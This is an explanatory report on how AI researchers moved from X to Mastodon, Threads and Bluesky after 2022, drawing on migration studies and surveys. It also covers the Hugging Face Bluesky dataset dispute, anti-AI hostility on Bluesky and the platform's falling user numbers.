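# AI researchers' move from X to Bluesky and other platforms

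## Why did AI researchers use Twitter, and where did they go first after 2022?

AI Twitter is the informal network of researchers, engineers, company staff and commentators who discuss artificial intelligence on Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X in July 2023. After the sale, and again around the US election of November 2024, many researchers opened accounts on rival networks, first Mastodon, then Threads and Bluesky. Most of those who joined Bluesky kept their X accounts, and *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (Fischer and Mills, 2026) describes X as the place where people in AI still break news and argue about it. The best data on the move cover academics in all fields. AI researchers are probably a small share of them, so these figures are only a rough guide to what happened in AI.

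### What AI Twitter was for

AI researchers used Twitter mostly to find out what to read. They post their papers online as preprints, often months before formal publication, and the big conferences accept thousands of papers. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, looked for large Twitter accounts that regularly shared new preprints and didn't mainly promote their owners' work. They found two, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. Half of the papers these two accounts shared had been online for 24 hours or less.

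Weissburg and colleagues then paired each shared paper with an unshared one from the same venue and year, on a similar topic and with authors of similar standing. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their pairs. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. Peer reviewers had scored the shared and unshared papers about equally, which suggests that the two weren't just picking papers that would have done well anyway, though scores existed for only 939 of 7,222 pairs. When the researchers used those scores to correct for qualities they could not measure directly, the estimated effect of sharing shrank but did not disappear. A post by one of these accounts therefore probably won a paper extra readers, though it is hard to estimate how many.

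People also used Twitter to argue and to keep up with each other. Five weeks after the sale, the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *How do we keep the community connected?* (2022) that he heard about new results on Twitter and saw which ones excited particular people. He also watched the fight over whether machine learning was a revolution or a disgrace, and followed people as they changed jobs. He could think of no other network that brought the whole field together. Specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, had their own community, "NLP Twitter". By 2021 it was busy enough for a group of researchers to build a search portal for it, *TweeNLP* (2021), with a page of the past week's popular tweets.

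### Which of Musk's changes drove people away

The earliest complaints were about moderation. In December 2022, users of Reddit's machine learning forum debated the question *Will there be a replacement for machine learning Twitter*. One had opened a Mastodon account because Twitter had begun banning accounts that promoted other social networks. He thought the rule, which was short-lived, was hypocritical of Musk, who preached free speech. Another said that AI Twitter had depended on trust in the old moderation team, and that the new team banned well-known people on a whim. Mollman (2022) reported a recent example in *Twitter suspends account of Paul Graham*. On 18 December, Twitter suspended Graham, the co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, who had supported Musk until then, after he tweeted about a Mastodon link.

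Many people in the same thread saw no reason to leave. The highest-scoring comment predicted that machine learning Twitter would stay on the platform. Another user said the only change they had noticed was that people who liked to stir up drama had become less visible, while paper announcements kept coming. The comments are pseudonymous, so it is unclear how many came from working researchers.

By August 2024 the complaints had shifted to the feed itself. In *Why you should join Bluesky*, Antoniak (2024) addressed scientists, particularly computer scientists, who discussed their research on X. She objected that X now paid users for engagement, which rewarded trolls and scammers, and that Musk had gutted the workforce and removed any meaningful identity verification. She saw real academics wasting time arguing with what were almost certainly bots. The advertisements had also got worse, and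 she had received one for a tool to undress women in photographs. She also objected to Musk himself, citing among other things his reported funding of a pro-Trump political group.

The timing of ChatGPT's release gave researchers a reason to stay on Twitter. Fischer and Mills point out that OpenAI released it about a month after Musk completed his purchase of the platform. Some researchers were therefore deciding whether to leave just as the field entered an exceptionally busy period, and much of the discussion was on Twitter.

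### The three alternatives

Mastodon has no single owner. A German non-profit develops the software, and anyone can use it to run a server with its own rules and moderators. The servers exchange posts, much as email providers exchange mail, so users can follow people on other servers. Posts appear in chronological order, with no algorithm to pick out the interesting ones. Users have a home feed of the people and hashtags they follow, a local feed of everything posted on their own server, and a "federated" feed that adds posts from outside accounts followed by anyone on their server.

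Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched Threads in July 2023. An algorithm ranks its main feed, though users can switch to one that shows only the accounts they follow. Antoniak advised scientists against using Threads because Meta was then openly discouraging political content there and scientists would be giving the company their data.

Bluesky began as a project inside Twitter. A separate company now runs it, and opened it to the public in February 2024. It looks and works much like the old Twitter: Antoniak often forgot which of the two apps she had open. Users can read the accounts they follow in order of time, or choose among custom feeds that other users have built, including one for AI. Three other features matter to this story:

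- A starter pack is a list of up to 150 accounts that a newcomer can follow all at once.
- A blocklist is a shared list whose subscribers mute or block every account on it.
- The open data stream carries every public post as it appears, and anyone may collect it. This makes Bluesky much easier to study than X.

In November 2022, though, Bluesky was not yet open, Threads did not exist, and Mastodon was where people went.

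### sigmoid.social

AI researchers moved quickly to Mastodon. The platform gained 489,003 users between 27 October 2022, when Musk took over Twitter, and 7 November (Cantrill, 2022, *Mastodon is struggling to keep up with a wave of Twitter defectors*). On 3 November, Navarro published *Everything I know about Mastodon* (2022), which she called a hastily written guide for data scientists who had heard that their colleagues were moving. A Mastodon server for AI, sigmoid.social, opened the next day.

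It was run by The Gradient, a volunteer non-profit that students and researchers at Stanford's AI lab founded in 2017 to publish a magazine about the field. Anyone interested in AI could join. The volunteers suggested hashtags for new members, which covered most of what people had done on Twitter: new papers, threads summarising papers, conference deadlines, complaints about peer review, hiring and job hunting. Because there was no algorithm to recommend posts, hashtags were one of the few ways for strangers to find them.

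Newcomers to Mastodon still had to find the people they already knew. *The Machine Learning Community is Moving to Mastodon* (Goodson, 2022), published on 22 November, offered a way to do this. Martin Goodson, one of the organisers of the London Machine Learning Meetup, followed a list of more than 150 machine learning accounts on Twitter and had noticed many of them moving. He collected their Mastodon addresses in a spreadsheet that anyone could export and upload to Mastodon to follow the whole group, much like a starter pack made by hand. The list mixed PhD students, professors and industry researchers, and leaned towards applied work. Goodson had evidence that people were opening Mastodon accounts but, despite his title, did not report that they were closing their Twitter accounts.

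By mid-December the server had about 5,500 active users, according to *Will there be a replacement for machine learning Twitter*, by a member of The Gradient's team. They included AK and Andrej Karpathy, one of the best-known researchers in the field. The server was very large for an academic Mastodon server. *Academic Mastodon Survey, November 2022* (Dombrowski, 2023) received replies from 22 such servers across all disciplines, and most had fewer than 500 users. But AK had not left Twitter, and Weissburg and colleagues were still collecting papers from the two curators' Twitter feeds in October 2023.

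The team member did not expect people to leave Twitter, either. He told the Reddit forum that he used both sites, and that sigmoid.social was not a one-for-one replacement because Twitter's algorithm was better at finding new things. Some visitors opened the wrong tab, saw posts from all over Mastodon, and concluded that the server was full of people complaining about Musk. They also disliked the interface and the way it scrambled threads. Even a user who recommended the server said that posts drew fewer replies.

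People did post some useful things there. One member posted a nine-part digest, *What happened last month in AI/ML safety research*, and then a fuller version on Substack. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main NLP conferences, used an account on sigmoid.social for official announcements. In one announcement it asked readers to help by "retweeting", so it had presumably written the text for Twitter first.

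Sigmoid.social stayed open, but most of its users stopped using it. Its front page showed 608 active users in July 2025. On 20 November 2026, mastodon.help, a directory of Mastodon servers, listed 449 active users out of 12,286 registered accounts. The active users numbered about a twelfth of those in December 2022. New members had signed up in only three of the previous twelve weeks. Only one of the eight most used hashtags that week, "aiethics", concerned AI.

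Some AI researchers joined Mastodon servers other than sigmoid.social. The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the claims companies make about language models, joined the Distributed AI Research Institute's server on the day sigmoid.social opened. In a pinned post, she writes that she uses Mastodon for public scholarship, as she once used Twitter, and that she finds it exhausting when strangers explain her own subject to her.

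### Why well-connected academics drifted back

Nobody seems to have tracked individual AI researchers on Mastodon, but a Penn State University study tracked academics in general. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2026) followed the accounts of 7,542 scholars every week until October 2023. All of them had added themselves to a public list of academics on Mastodon by the start of November 2022. The list covered 50 disciplines, from law to astrophysics. The only discipline with AI in its name, medical AI, had 23 people.

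The number of these scholars who posted at least once during the month fell from 7,505 in November 2022 to 2,398 in October 2023. Between 10% and 20% dropped out in a typical month, but there was a small revival in July 2023, when Twitter limited how many posts a user could read and changed its name.

The researchers could also check the matching Twitter accounts for 3,131 of them. About 80% had tweeted after 1 November 2023. About 40% were active on Twitter and had also lasted more than seven months on Mastodon. Keeping up accounts on competing platforms at once is called multi-homing. Only 7% had stayed on Mastodon and either locked their Twitter account or stopped using it. Wang and colleagues say that most returned to Twitter, which is a bit strong, because a single late tweet was enough to count as active and many of these people may never have stopped using Twitter.

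The outcome is puzzling because the scholars moved together and followed one another once they arrived, which is supposed to make a move work. Wang and colleagues argue that the fellow scholars on the list were only a small part of each person's Twitter audience, which many had built up over more than a decade, and that the rest of that audience had stayed on Twitter. For example, van Deursen, a software engineering researcher, wrote in *Exit Twitter. Enter Mastodon?* that after about ten months on his second Mastodon server he had a network of 300 to 400 people, against more than 4,000 followers on Twitter, although he found the conversations on Mastodon better.

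To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues estimated how various traits changed the risk that a scholar would stop posting on Mastodon. A Twitter following one standard deviation larger than average was associated with an 11% higher risk, which fits the explanation but is a modest effect. Scholars' early audience on Mastodon seems to have mattered more, as a similar increase in early followers there was associated with a 28% lower risk. Mastodon made that audience hard to find because its search covered only hashtags and profiles.

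Scholars on servers devoted to a subject also lasted longer. In information security, where most people gathered on one server, 41% were still posting after about eleven months, compared with a quarter of the whole sample. sigmoid.social didn't do well over four years, though this pattern suggests it should have, possibly because Mastodon became an uncomfortable place to be enthusiastic about AI. *Fediverse Report #158*, an issue of a newsletter on Mastodon and related networks, discusses the community's "anti-ai sentiment" and the worry that it has become an echo chamber.

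The scholars in the Penn State sample were volunteers who joined in the first days, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most. Scholars who joined later may well have given up sooner.

### Threads

Threads had enough users but still did not become a centre for AI. In January 2026 it had 141.5 million daily users on mobile devices, compared with 125 million for X. Fischer and Mills cite these figures, from the analytics firm Similarweb, in the same article that calls X the AI community's group chat.

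The best-known AI researcher on Threads was Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist. He used it both to criticize others in the field and to share news. The Decoder reported a Threads post in which he called Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, either intellectually dishonest or deluded for warning about powerful AI while building it. In November 2025 he announced on Threads that he would leave Meta at the end of the year to found a company (Engadget, *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years*). But LeCun worked for Meta, which owns Threads, so his use of it is a poor guide to what other researchers would choose, and even he posted the same announcement on LinkedIn, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

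## How many researchers moved to Bluesky, and what made them move?

By December 2024, nearly one in five academics on X had opened a Bluesky account, and most of them kept their X account. Academics in computing and engineering joined at a slightly lower rate than average. Nobody seems to have counted AI researchers separately.

### How many academics joined

In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2026), Quelle, Denker and colleagues looked for 276,431 academics from X among the 16.7 million Bluesky accounts they had collected by 10 December 2024. Most were established, full-time academics who published regularly, so the sample probably misses many of the students and company engineers who make up AI Twitter.

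Quelle and colleagues matched academics to Bluesky accounts in two steps. For each academic, software picked out up to 30 accounts with a similar name, username or profile description. A language model, which they had trained on hand-checked pairs, then identified which of these, if any, belonged to the same person. Searching only for identical usernames would have missed nearly half of the academics who joined, because just 53% used the same one on both sites. In a test, 97% of the matches the model made were correct, and it found 93% of the true ones. A hand search for 1,500 randomly chosen academics found 267 (18%) on Bluesky, the same rate the software found for the whole sample.

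Quelle and colleagues count anyone in the sample who opens a Bluesky account as having transitioned, even if they keep using X. The 18% transition rate includes many people whose X accounts had been idle for years. Among academics who had used X at all since the start of 2024, 27% joined Bluesky. Transition rates were 31.3% in arts and humanities and 26.8% in the social sciences, but only 15.7% in engineering and computer science and 13.3% in medicine and health.

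Yet academics who posted about AI were unusually likely to join. Quelle and colleagues searched academics' tweets for keywords on 14 political, economic and technological topics, and on everyday topics such as cooking for comparison. They estimated how much mentioning each topic raised a person's chance of joining, holding field, country, gender and Twitter activity constant. Twitter itself, affirmative action and AI were most strongly associated with joining. Mentioning AI was associated with an increase of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for cooking and none for Donald Trump.

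This is consistent with the low rate in computing, because most people who mention AI are not AI researchers. A single tweet containing "machine learning" was enough to count someone as mentioning AI, whatever their field or opinion of the technology. The estimate also compares people within the same field, such as historians who mentioned AI with historians who didn't. People who mentioned AI could therefore be more likely to join than their colleagues in every field, even if computing had a low rate overall.

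The 15.7% may also be slightly low for computer scientists, because it combines them with engineers. When Quelle and colleagues estimated the two groups separately, holding the same factors constant, engineers were 2.6 points less likely to join than academics in the study's reference field, while the gap for computer scientists was only 0.3 points.

### The election wave and the ordinary days

Academics were early to Bluesky. About half of those who joined did so before 6 February 2024, when newcomers still needed an invitation, compared with about a fifth of the general public. These early arrivals had been busy on Twitter, with 59% more followers and 62% more posts than the academics who came later. Quelle and colleagues also identified five short surges:

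| Dates | Event | Academics who joined |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 July 2023 | Twitter limits how many posts users can read | 473 |
| 19–20 September 2023 | X's leadership suggests charging all users a monthly fee | 1,016 |
| 6–7 February 2024 | Bluesky opens to the public | 417 |
| 31 August 2024 | Brazil suspends X | 153 |
| 6–14 November 2024 | Aftermath of the US election | 6,077 |

The election wave was by far the largest. About an eighth of all the academics who joined did so in those nine days, including 1,759 on the busiest day. But the five surges together account for only 16% of the total, and most academics joined on days without a notable event.

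Researchers likely moved partly because they saw people they knew join Bluesky. This is hard to prove because people who follow each other tend to be alike. Two sociologists who both dislike Musk might read the same news and join in the same week without noticing each other's move.

The suspension in Brazil offered a way round this problem. On 30 August 2024 the country's Supreme Court banned X, for reasons that had nothing to do with who followed whom in academia. Quelle and colleagues used the ban in four steps:

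1. They checked that it had moved Brazilians. About 7% of the 4,021 Brazilian academics joined Bluesky within 30 days, compared with 0.37% of the whole sample.
2. They set the Brazilians aside and took 239,917 academics in other countries, who could still use X and had not yet joined Bluesky.
3. They sorted these people by how many Brazilian academics they had followed before the ban. Most (202,729) had followed none, 31,592 had followed between one and three, and 5,596 had followed four or more.
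4. They compared how often each group joined Bluesky, day by day, from two weeks before the ban until 30 days after it.

Before the ban, joining rates in the three groups moved mostly in parallel. Afterwards, people who followed Brazilians joined more often, and the difference grew with the number of Brazilians they followed. Those who followed at least four were over 7% more likely to join than those who followed none, and two-thirds of the increase came in the first week. Similarity between friends cannot easily explain why the groups diverged on that date. But Brazilians disappeared from X as many of them joined Bluesky, so some of their followers may have joined to keep reading them rather than to follow a friend's example.

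The ban covered only a few weeks, and its effect abroad was small. To measure the influence of contacts over the whole two years, Quelle and colleagues used a second method. For each day, they paired each academic who had just seen a contact join Bluesky with a similar academic who had not, using 225 characteristics measured at least a week earlier. A contact's move roughly doubled a person's chance of joining the next day, and the chance returned to about normal within a week. The effect was strongest when the two people followed each other.

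The doubling is small in absolute terms, because the average chance of joining on any given day was only about one in 4,000. It still mattered because most academics on X follow many people, so they had many days on which their chance of joining was doubled. Without matching, the effect would have looked much larger, because similarity accounted for 62% of the apparent influence of one contact's move, and for up to 93% when more than three contacts had moved in the same week. Matching can only remove the effect of measured similarities, so the corrected figure may still be somewhat too high.

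### Why nobody had to wait for everyone else

Theories of how people change platforms often predict that people will wait until a good share of their contacts have moved, because moving takes effort and an empty network is useless. Researchers call this complex contagion. In simple contagion, each contact who joins gives a person a separate chance of joining, just as each infected contact gives them a separate chance of catching a cold. If each contact who joins has a probability β of leading the person to join, then *m* such contacts give a probability of 1 − (1 − β)^*m*.

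Quelle and colleagues simulated simple and complex contagion on the real network of who followed whom, along with moves set off by events and moves with no outside cause. They trained a classifier on the simulated moves and applied it to the real ones. It attributed 64% of the real moves to simple contagion, 32% to events and only 4% to complex contagion. These shares are uncertain because the classifier scored only 0.70 on the simulated data, where 1 would be perfect. But a separate test also suggested simple contagion, since well-connected academics tended to join earlier, as one would expect if a single contact is often enough to prompt a move.

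Their explanation is that joining Bluesky was easy because nobody had to give up X. This explains why people tried Bluesky better than why they stayed, since Mastodon users didn't have to give up X either, and most of the early arrivals there stopped posting within a year. Finding old contacts quickly seems to have helped people stay on Bluesky. Academics who re-followed 10 percentage points more of their available Twitter contacts on the first day stayed 16% longer and posted about 10% more, though this may be because keen users do more of everything.

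Scientists give both social and political reasons for moving. Shiffman and Wester, in *Scientists No Longer Find Twitter Professionally Useful, and Have Switched to Bluesky* (2025), surveyed 813 scientists and science educators who had used Twitter and now used Bluesky. Asked in an open-ended question why they had joined Bluesky, 44% said that colleagues had invited them or had already moved, 30% said they disliked Musk, and 28% said that Twitter had become less useful (people could give more than one reason). Only 4% had joined for Bluesky's attractions without also considering Twitter's decline.

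The survey is weak evidence about AI researchers. Two-fifths of the respondents worked in ecology, biology or environmental science, and the list of fields had no category for computing.

### Most kept their X accounts

Most academics who joined Bluesky kept their X accounts. Across all fields, 18.6% of those who joined had deleted their X accounts by early 2025. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 engineering and computing academics with X accounts, about 157 would join Bluesky at the rate for their field. If they deleted X at the all-fields rate, about 29 of the 157 would delete their X accounts and the other 128 would keep both. The deletion rate in computing may well be different.

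The other 843 never join Bluesky, but 97 of them would still delete their X accounts, based on the 11.5% deletion rate among academics in the study who had not joined. In the full sample, about three-quarters of the academics who deleted their X accounts had not joined Bluesky. Some may have moved to Mastodon or LinkedIn, and others may have stopped using this kind of site.

The 128 people with both accounts are multi-homing. Antoniak recommended this in August 2024, when she told computer scientists that they could keep their Twitter accounts and that adding Bluesky took little effort. Quelle and colleagues see it as a kind of insurance. People with large audiences on X have the most to lose if the site gets worse, so they build a second one elsewhere while keeping the first. This would explain why heavy Twitter users were more likely to join Bluesky than light ones.

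About two-thirds of the academics who joined Bluesky kept their X accounts and counted as active there. However, "active" seems to have included anyone who had posted at any point between 2022 and early 2025, so some of them may have stopped posting by the end of that period.

Shiffman and Wester's respondents had moved much more decisively. Two-fifths had deleted their Twitter accounts, 48% still had one but used it much less or not at all, and only 11% were still active there. The survey's timing may explain some of the gap, but most of it is probably due to who answered. The survey included only people who had joined Bluesky, and Shiffman recruited them through his own accounts after publicly advising scientists to leave Twitter. Quelle and colleagues' deletion rate is the better guide to academics as a whole.

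Counts of posts about research also suggest that academics were using both sites. Digital Science, a company that tracks online mentions of research, found that in March 2025 Bluesky for the first time carried more posts than X about papers published that year, according to Times Higher Education's *X’s dominance ‘over’ as Bluesky becomes new hub for research* (2025). X still had far more posts about research overall. Mike Taylor of Digital Science thought Bluesky had more original content but that people posting on X might reach bigger audiences.

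Post counts don't measure how many researchers moved, because one enthusiastic user can post about dozens of papers, and some accounts do little else. The company's figures also cover all fields, not just AI. *X's Altmetric hegemony 'ending', with Bluesky 'clear alternative'* (Times Higher Education, 2025) describes a later study of almost 15,000 papers, which likewise found that discussion had spread across the two sites after a surge on Bluesky around the election. But those papers came from general science journals and from library and information science, while AI researchers publish mostly at their own conferences.

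### Which AI researchers joined

Some AI researchers had settled on Bluesky well before the election. In her August 2024 post, Antoniak offered the 500 accounts she followed as a starting point for people in machine learning, language processing and the digital humanities. She also recommended the hashtag #MLSky and an account that posted a daily digest of new papers on language processing.

Many more researchers arrived in November, and starter packs helped them find one another. *Trying Bluesky* (Jaiswal, 2024) listed the most common packs for language processing and machine learning as of 24 November, along with tools for finding old Twitter contacts and copying over old tweets. Jaiswal, a machine learning researcher, had joined out of disappointment with the "political stronghold over Twitter". Staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, made their own pack. One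 of them wrote that most of the team were "already on X and now also joining Bluesky", an example of multi-homing (using several platforms at once).

These packs probably helped the people in them. According to Lancaster University's *‘Starter packs’ have played a central role in Bluesky’s rapid growth*, packs accounted for up to 43% of new follows on Bluesky at peak periods, and users in a pack gained up to 85% more followers than similar users who were not. The benefits went mostly to those members, however, and *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025) warns that packs may have made popular users even more popular. A well-known professor in several packs could rebuild an audience quickly, while an unknown PhD student still had to be noticed by someone making a pack.

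The AI starter packs don't show how many AI researchers joined Bluesky, because the same person can appear in several packs and a pack's creator can change it at any time. A count should be possible, since *Bootstrapping Social Networks* used data on all of the roughly 335,000 packs then on Bluesky, including their members and descriptions. But nobody seems to have published a count for AI researchers.

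There is also no count that compares different kinds of AI researcher. University researchers and AI ethics researchers may have moved more than company researchers and AI safety researchers, who work on preventing serious harm from advanced systems. Ethics researchers often come from the humanities and social sciences, where transition rates were highest. University researchers who study AI's effects on society also spoke warmly of the move. Erik Brynjolfsson, who runs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, told Times Higher Education that Bluesky was increasingly doing the job Twitter used to do. Claes de Vreese, professor of AI and society at the University of Amsterdam, said that X was "history" for most scholars, though he did not think Bluesky had become their central space. By contrast, Fischer and Mills describe researchers at the leading AI companies still gathering on X in September 2026.

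But many company and safety researchers opened Bluesky accounts too. Flashes, an app that displays Bluesky profiles, lists Soumith Chintala, who co-founded the widely used AI software PyTorch and led it at Meta, and JF Puget, a director at the chipmaker NVIDIA. It also lists safety researchers at Google DeepMind, including Sebastian Farquhar and Noah Goodman. Having an account doesn't mean somebody uses it much. Andrej Karpathy has a Bluesky profile, for example, but he coined the term "vibe coding" on X in 2025. Yan recounts in *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* that a row over a dataset of Bluesky posts had left AI developers feeling unwelcome by the end of November, so some who came that month may have soon lost interest.

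Some university researchers kept using X, too. On 19 November 2024 Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor who works on neuroscience and AI, posted on Bluesky that scientists had to defend public research funding on X, where people were questioning it, and linked to his X post. The Transmitter's *Huge influx of neuroscientists migrates to Bluesky* reproduces the post as an example of researchers' reservations about the move.

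*AI discourse analyzed*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the closest thing to a map of the AI community, but it cannot show whether ethics researchers left X more often than safety researchers. It built its map by starting from about 50 Twitter accounts known for discussing AI and tracing whom they followed, so it misses anyone who had already left. Separately, it used Bluesky posts to represent left-leaning people outside AI safety circles. These choices show where the authors expected to find each group. One of the five groups on the map consisted of sceptics who wanted more attention to present harms such as bias, but some of their tweets may date from as early as March 2023, so they are only weak evidence that these critics stayed. On the available evidence, university and ethics researchers probably moved more, but nobody has measured by how much.

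## Why did Bluesky not become the main place to discuss AI?

The most likely reason is that researchers at the big AI companies never moved to Bluesky in large numbers, so people still had to be on X to follow AI news. Many Bluesky users were also hostile to AI, which drove away some of the people who had come. Bluesky has since lost about half its regular app users, but that happened too late to be the original cause.

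### The dataset dispute

In November 2024, Bluesky looked like a good place for people who did not want AI trained on their posts. X's new terms of service, which let outside companies train AI on users' posts, took effect on 15 November. The same day, Bluesky announced that it did not train generative AI on users' posts and had "no intention of doing so", according to Engadget's *The suddenly hot Bluesky says it won’t train AI on your posts*. Bluesky did use AI to help moderate posts.

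Bluesky could make this promise only for itself. Its spokesperson Emily Liu compared the network to the open web, where site owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it. Bhaskar (2024) quotes her as saying that Bluesky wanted outsiders to respect users' consent and was discussing how to achieve that. Many users evidently missed this limitation. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* describes people who had left X over AI training and were aghast that anyone could build a training dataset from Bluesky.

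On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, published a dataset of a million Bluesky posts for machine learning research. He had collected them from Bluesky's open data stream. He suggested using them to study conversations and moderation, or to train and test language models, and ruled out using them to build bots or extract personal information. The posts were not anonymous, because each included its author's account identifier, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024).

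Van Strien received hundreds of angry replies, including accusations of theft and, according to Yan, death threats. He took the data down within hours. In his apology, which Silicon Republic dates to 27 November, he said he had wanted to help people build tools for Bluesky but had violated "principles of transparency and consent in data collection". He left the dataset's page open so people could keep discussing it.

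The protest got one dataset removed, but other people responded by publishing much larger ones, some of them plainly to annoy the people who had complained. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* found sets of two million, eight million and 298 million posts on Hugging Face, and at least six more. The description of the largest one mocked an imaginary user who objected to being in it. Bluesky suspended the developer behind the two-million-post set, then reinstated him.

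### Should van Strien have asked first?

The users' best argument was that publishing a post for others to read doesn't mean agreeing to every other use of it. In *Discussion about dataset removal*, the user tobiasdrundridge accepted that anyone could collect the posts, but said the objection was to being "treated like a resource" and had nothing to do with law or copyright. Artists had a more specific complaint, because some had joined Bluesky to keep their work out of AI training, and Bluesky had told them eleven days earlier that it heard their concerns. Another problem was practical, since users who delete a post from Bluesky can't delete it from copies that strangers have downloaded.

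The law may have partly supported them. Neil Brown, a lawyer who specialises in internet law, told 404 Media that the European Union's data protection law does not let people freely use personal data just because someone has made it public. Whether that law covers a given dataset depends on where its maker and the people in it are.

The researchers' best argument was that the posts were public and the data stream was open by design, so anyone could build the same dataset in a few hours, and companies could do it without telling anybody. If users punish only the people who publish their datasets, the data will still exist, but independent researchers won't have it. One participant in the Hugging Face discussion gave an example of how the dataset could be used, which was to check how often image descriptions for blind users are accurate. Others pointed out that a million short posts are of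 little use for training a large language model.

Both arguments are reasonable, and an earlier dataset suggests a compromise. Academics had already published 235 million Bluesky posts that year for research on misinformation. According to 404 Media, they anonymised the data and explained how people could ask to be left out. Van Strien could have done the same with little harm to research. This would have answered the complaint about identifiable posts, though it would not have satisfied people who wanted nothing to do with AI. Several people at Hugging Face, including its chief executive, Clem Delangue, seem to have agreed that he had made a mistake.

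Bluesky eventually responded by proposing "user intents", which *ATmosphere Report* (2025) describes as a machine-readable signal much like robots.txt, with no legal force. Users could state whether they allowed four kinds of reuse: generative AI, bulk datasets, public archives and copying to other networks. In 2026 the developer ngerakines was still suggesting changes to the proposal, such as letting people allow an AI system to look up their posts but not train on them.

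### What the dispute did to AI users

Many of van Strien's colleagues at Hugging Face ended up on anti-AI blocklists because he worked there. Yan was also listed, and thinks that many other accounts discussing machine learning were too. A researcher on a popular blocklist could lose many potential readers at once, including people who had never seen the researcher's posts.

Yan collected what AI practitioners said afterwards. One had expected Bluesky to be "the next data twitter" but was now taking a break from it. Another had wanted to try it but had lost all desire to. A third had liked the community until the row, and said Hugging Face staff and researchers were the only people who had really moved there.

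Yan doesn't say how many comments he read or how he chose these, and he was a target himself. He had started a list of abusive anti-AI accounts so that he could mute them. Someone on the list showed it to about 20,000 followers, and strangers began leaving anti-AI comments under his posts, even under a Thanksgiving message. He still planned to keep using both Bluesky and X.

Yan also found that only 10% to 20% of the accounts that criticised the dataset belonged to artists, writers, or people who posted adult material and may have worried about losing control of it. Most of the rest had ordinary profiles, which suggests that dislike of AI went well beyond people whose work or privacy was obviously at stake.

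The hostility lasted. In September 2025 the technology writer Anil Dash asked when critics of AI would try anything other than "condescending rants", in a post quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025). In August 2026 Mike Masnick, a member of Bluesky's board, wrote that several people he knew had left Bluesky for X. They used AI agents in their work and felt that any mention of this on Bluesky brought ridicule. Masnick has reason to want Bluesky to succeed, so his account is more credible than a rival's would be, but it concerns only a few acquaintances, and he does not say that any of them do AI research.

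The blogger John Gruber (2026), who quotes Masnick's posts, had a similar experience. He had argued that watermarking AI-generated text (altering its word choices so that software can detect it) would make the writing worse. Elsewhere, people disputed this claim. On Bluesky, many replied that he must be using AI to write his articles and was afraid of getting caught.

Some AI enthusiasts block their critics, too. Ghedin (2026) reports that one of Bluesky's technical advisers subscribed to a blocklist of more than 300,000 anti-AI accounts.

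### Attie

Bluesky met the same hostility when it launched its own AI product. On 28 March 2026, its former chief executive Jay Graber announced Attie, a separate app that uses AI to build feeds from people's descriptions in ordinary language. Graber said that AI should serve people rather than platforms. Users' replies included "Cool! How do we block it?", which Tangermann (2026) quoted in *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI*.

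Within days, about 125,000 accounts had blocked the profile of Attie, Bluesky's AI service, and about 1,500 followed it, according to the Mashable report quoted in beSpacific's *Bluesky’s new AI is being rejected by users*. Only US Vice President JD Vance had more blocks. The number of blocks later reached about 141,000, according to ForkLog's *Bluesky’s AI Service Ranks High in Platform Blocks*.

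The blocks show that Bluesky has a large and organised group of users who dislike AI products, but not what the typical user thinks or how that user would treat a researcher posting about a new paper. Attie was open only to conference attendees and people on a waiting list, so almost nobody who blocked it had tried it, as Applied Humanism's *What 143,000 Blocks Actually Mean* (2026) points out. Blocking an account is also very easy, especially when others are encouraging it. The 125,000 accounts that blocked Attie equal only a little over 1% of the number of people who used Bluesky's mobile app each month that spring.

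### The shrinking audience

Bluesky's mobile app averaged about 22.1 million monthly users at the end of 2024 and 10.7 million in April to June 2026, a fall of about 52%. *Bluesky lost half its active users* (Lagidze, 2026) takes these figures from an August 2026 TechCrunch report on Similarweb's data.

About two-thirds of the fall happened within roughly six months of the peak, as one might expect after many people joined out of curiosity. Similarweb's figure for June 2026 was 10.4 million, down 27.2% in a year, which implies about 14.3 million in June 2025.

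The figures leave out a good deal:

- They cover only the mobile app, and many people read Bluesky in a web browser. Similarweb counted 56.2 million visits to the website in November 2024, according to ABC News' *Bluesky finds with growth comes growing pains — and bots*, though one person can make many visits.
- They are one firm's estimates. Bluesky publishes its number of registered accounts, nearly 46 million, but not how many people use them.
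- They say nothing about AI researchers, who could have left faster or slower than everyone else.

Even so, Bluesky is much smaller than its rivals. In July 2026, its app had about 3 million daily users, compared with 123.7 million for X and 147 million for Threads, according to The Desk. Daring Fireball's *Bluesky’s Active User Base Is Shrinking* (2026) warns against trusting such estimates, but adds that even with three times as many users as Similarweb estimates, Bluesky would be about a tenth the size of either rival.

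### Which explanation fits best

The shrinking audience is the weakest of the three explanations. Yan's contacts were losing interest in November 2024, the same month Bluesky's app gained 7.6 million monthly users. A large audience also wasn't enough to attract the AI community to Threads. Bluesky's decline probably matters more now, because it gives people who left less reason to come back.

Hostility explains more, and it fits the reasons people gave for leaving, in accounts dated from November 2024 to August 2026. But Yan's third commenter thought few people outside Hugging Face and research had really moved even before the row. Hostility also can't explain why AI researchers had stayed on Twitter in the two years before that, when Bluesky was small and closed to the public for much of that time.

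The absence of company researchers fits this timing better. Much of the news in AI comes from a few companies, whose staff announce and argue about it on X. Anyone who wants to follow or join that conversation needs X, whatever they think of Musk, and a second network has to offer something extra to be worth their time. Academics in many other fields don't depend on a few companies, which may be why Bluesky worked better for them.

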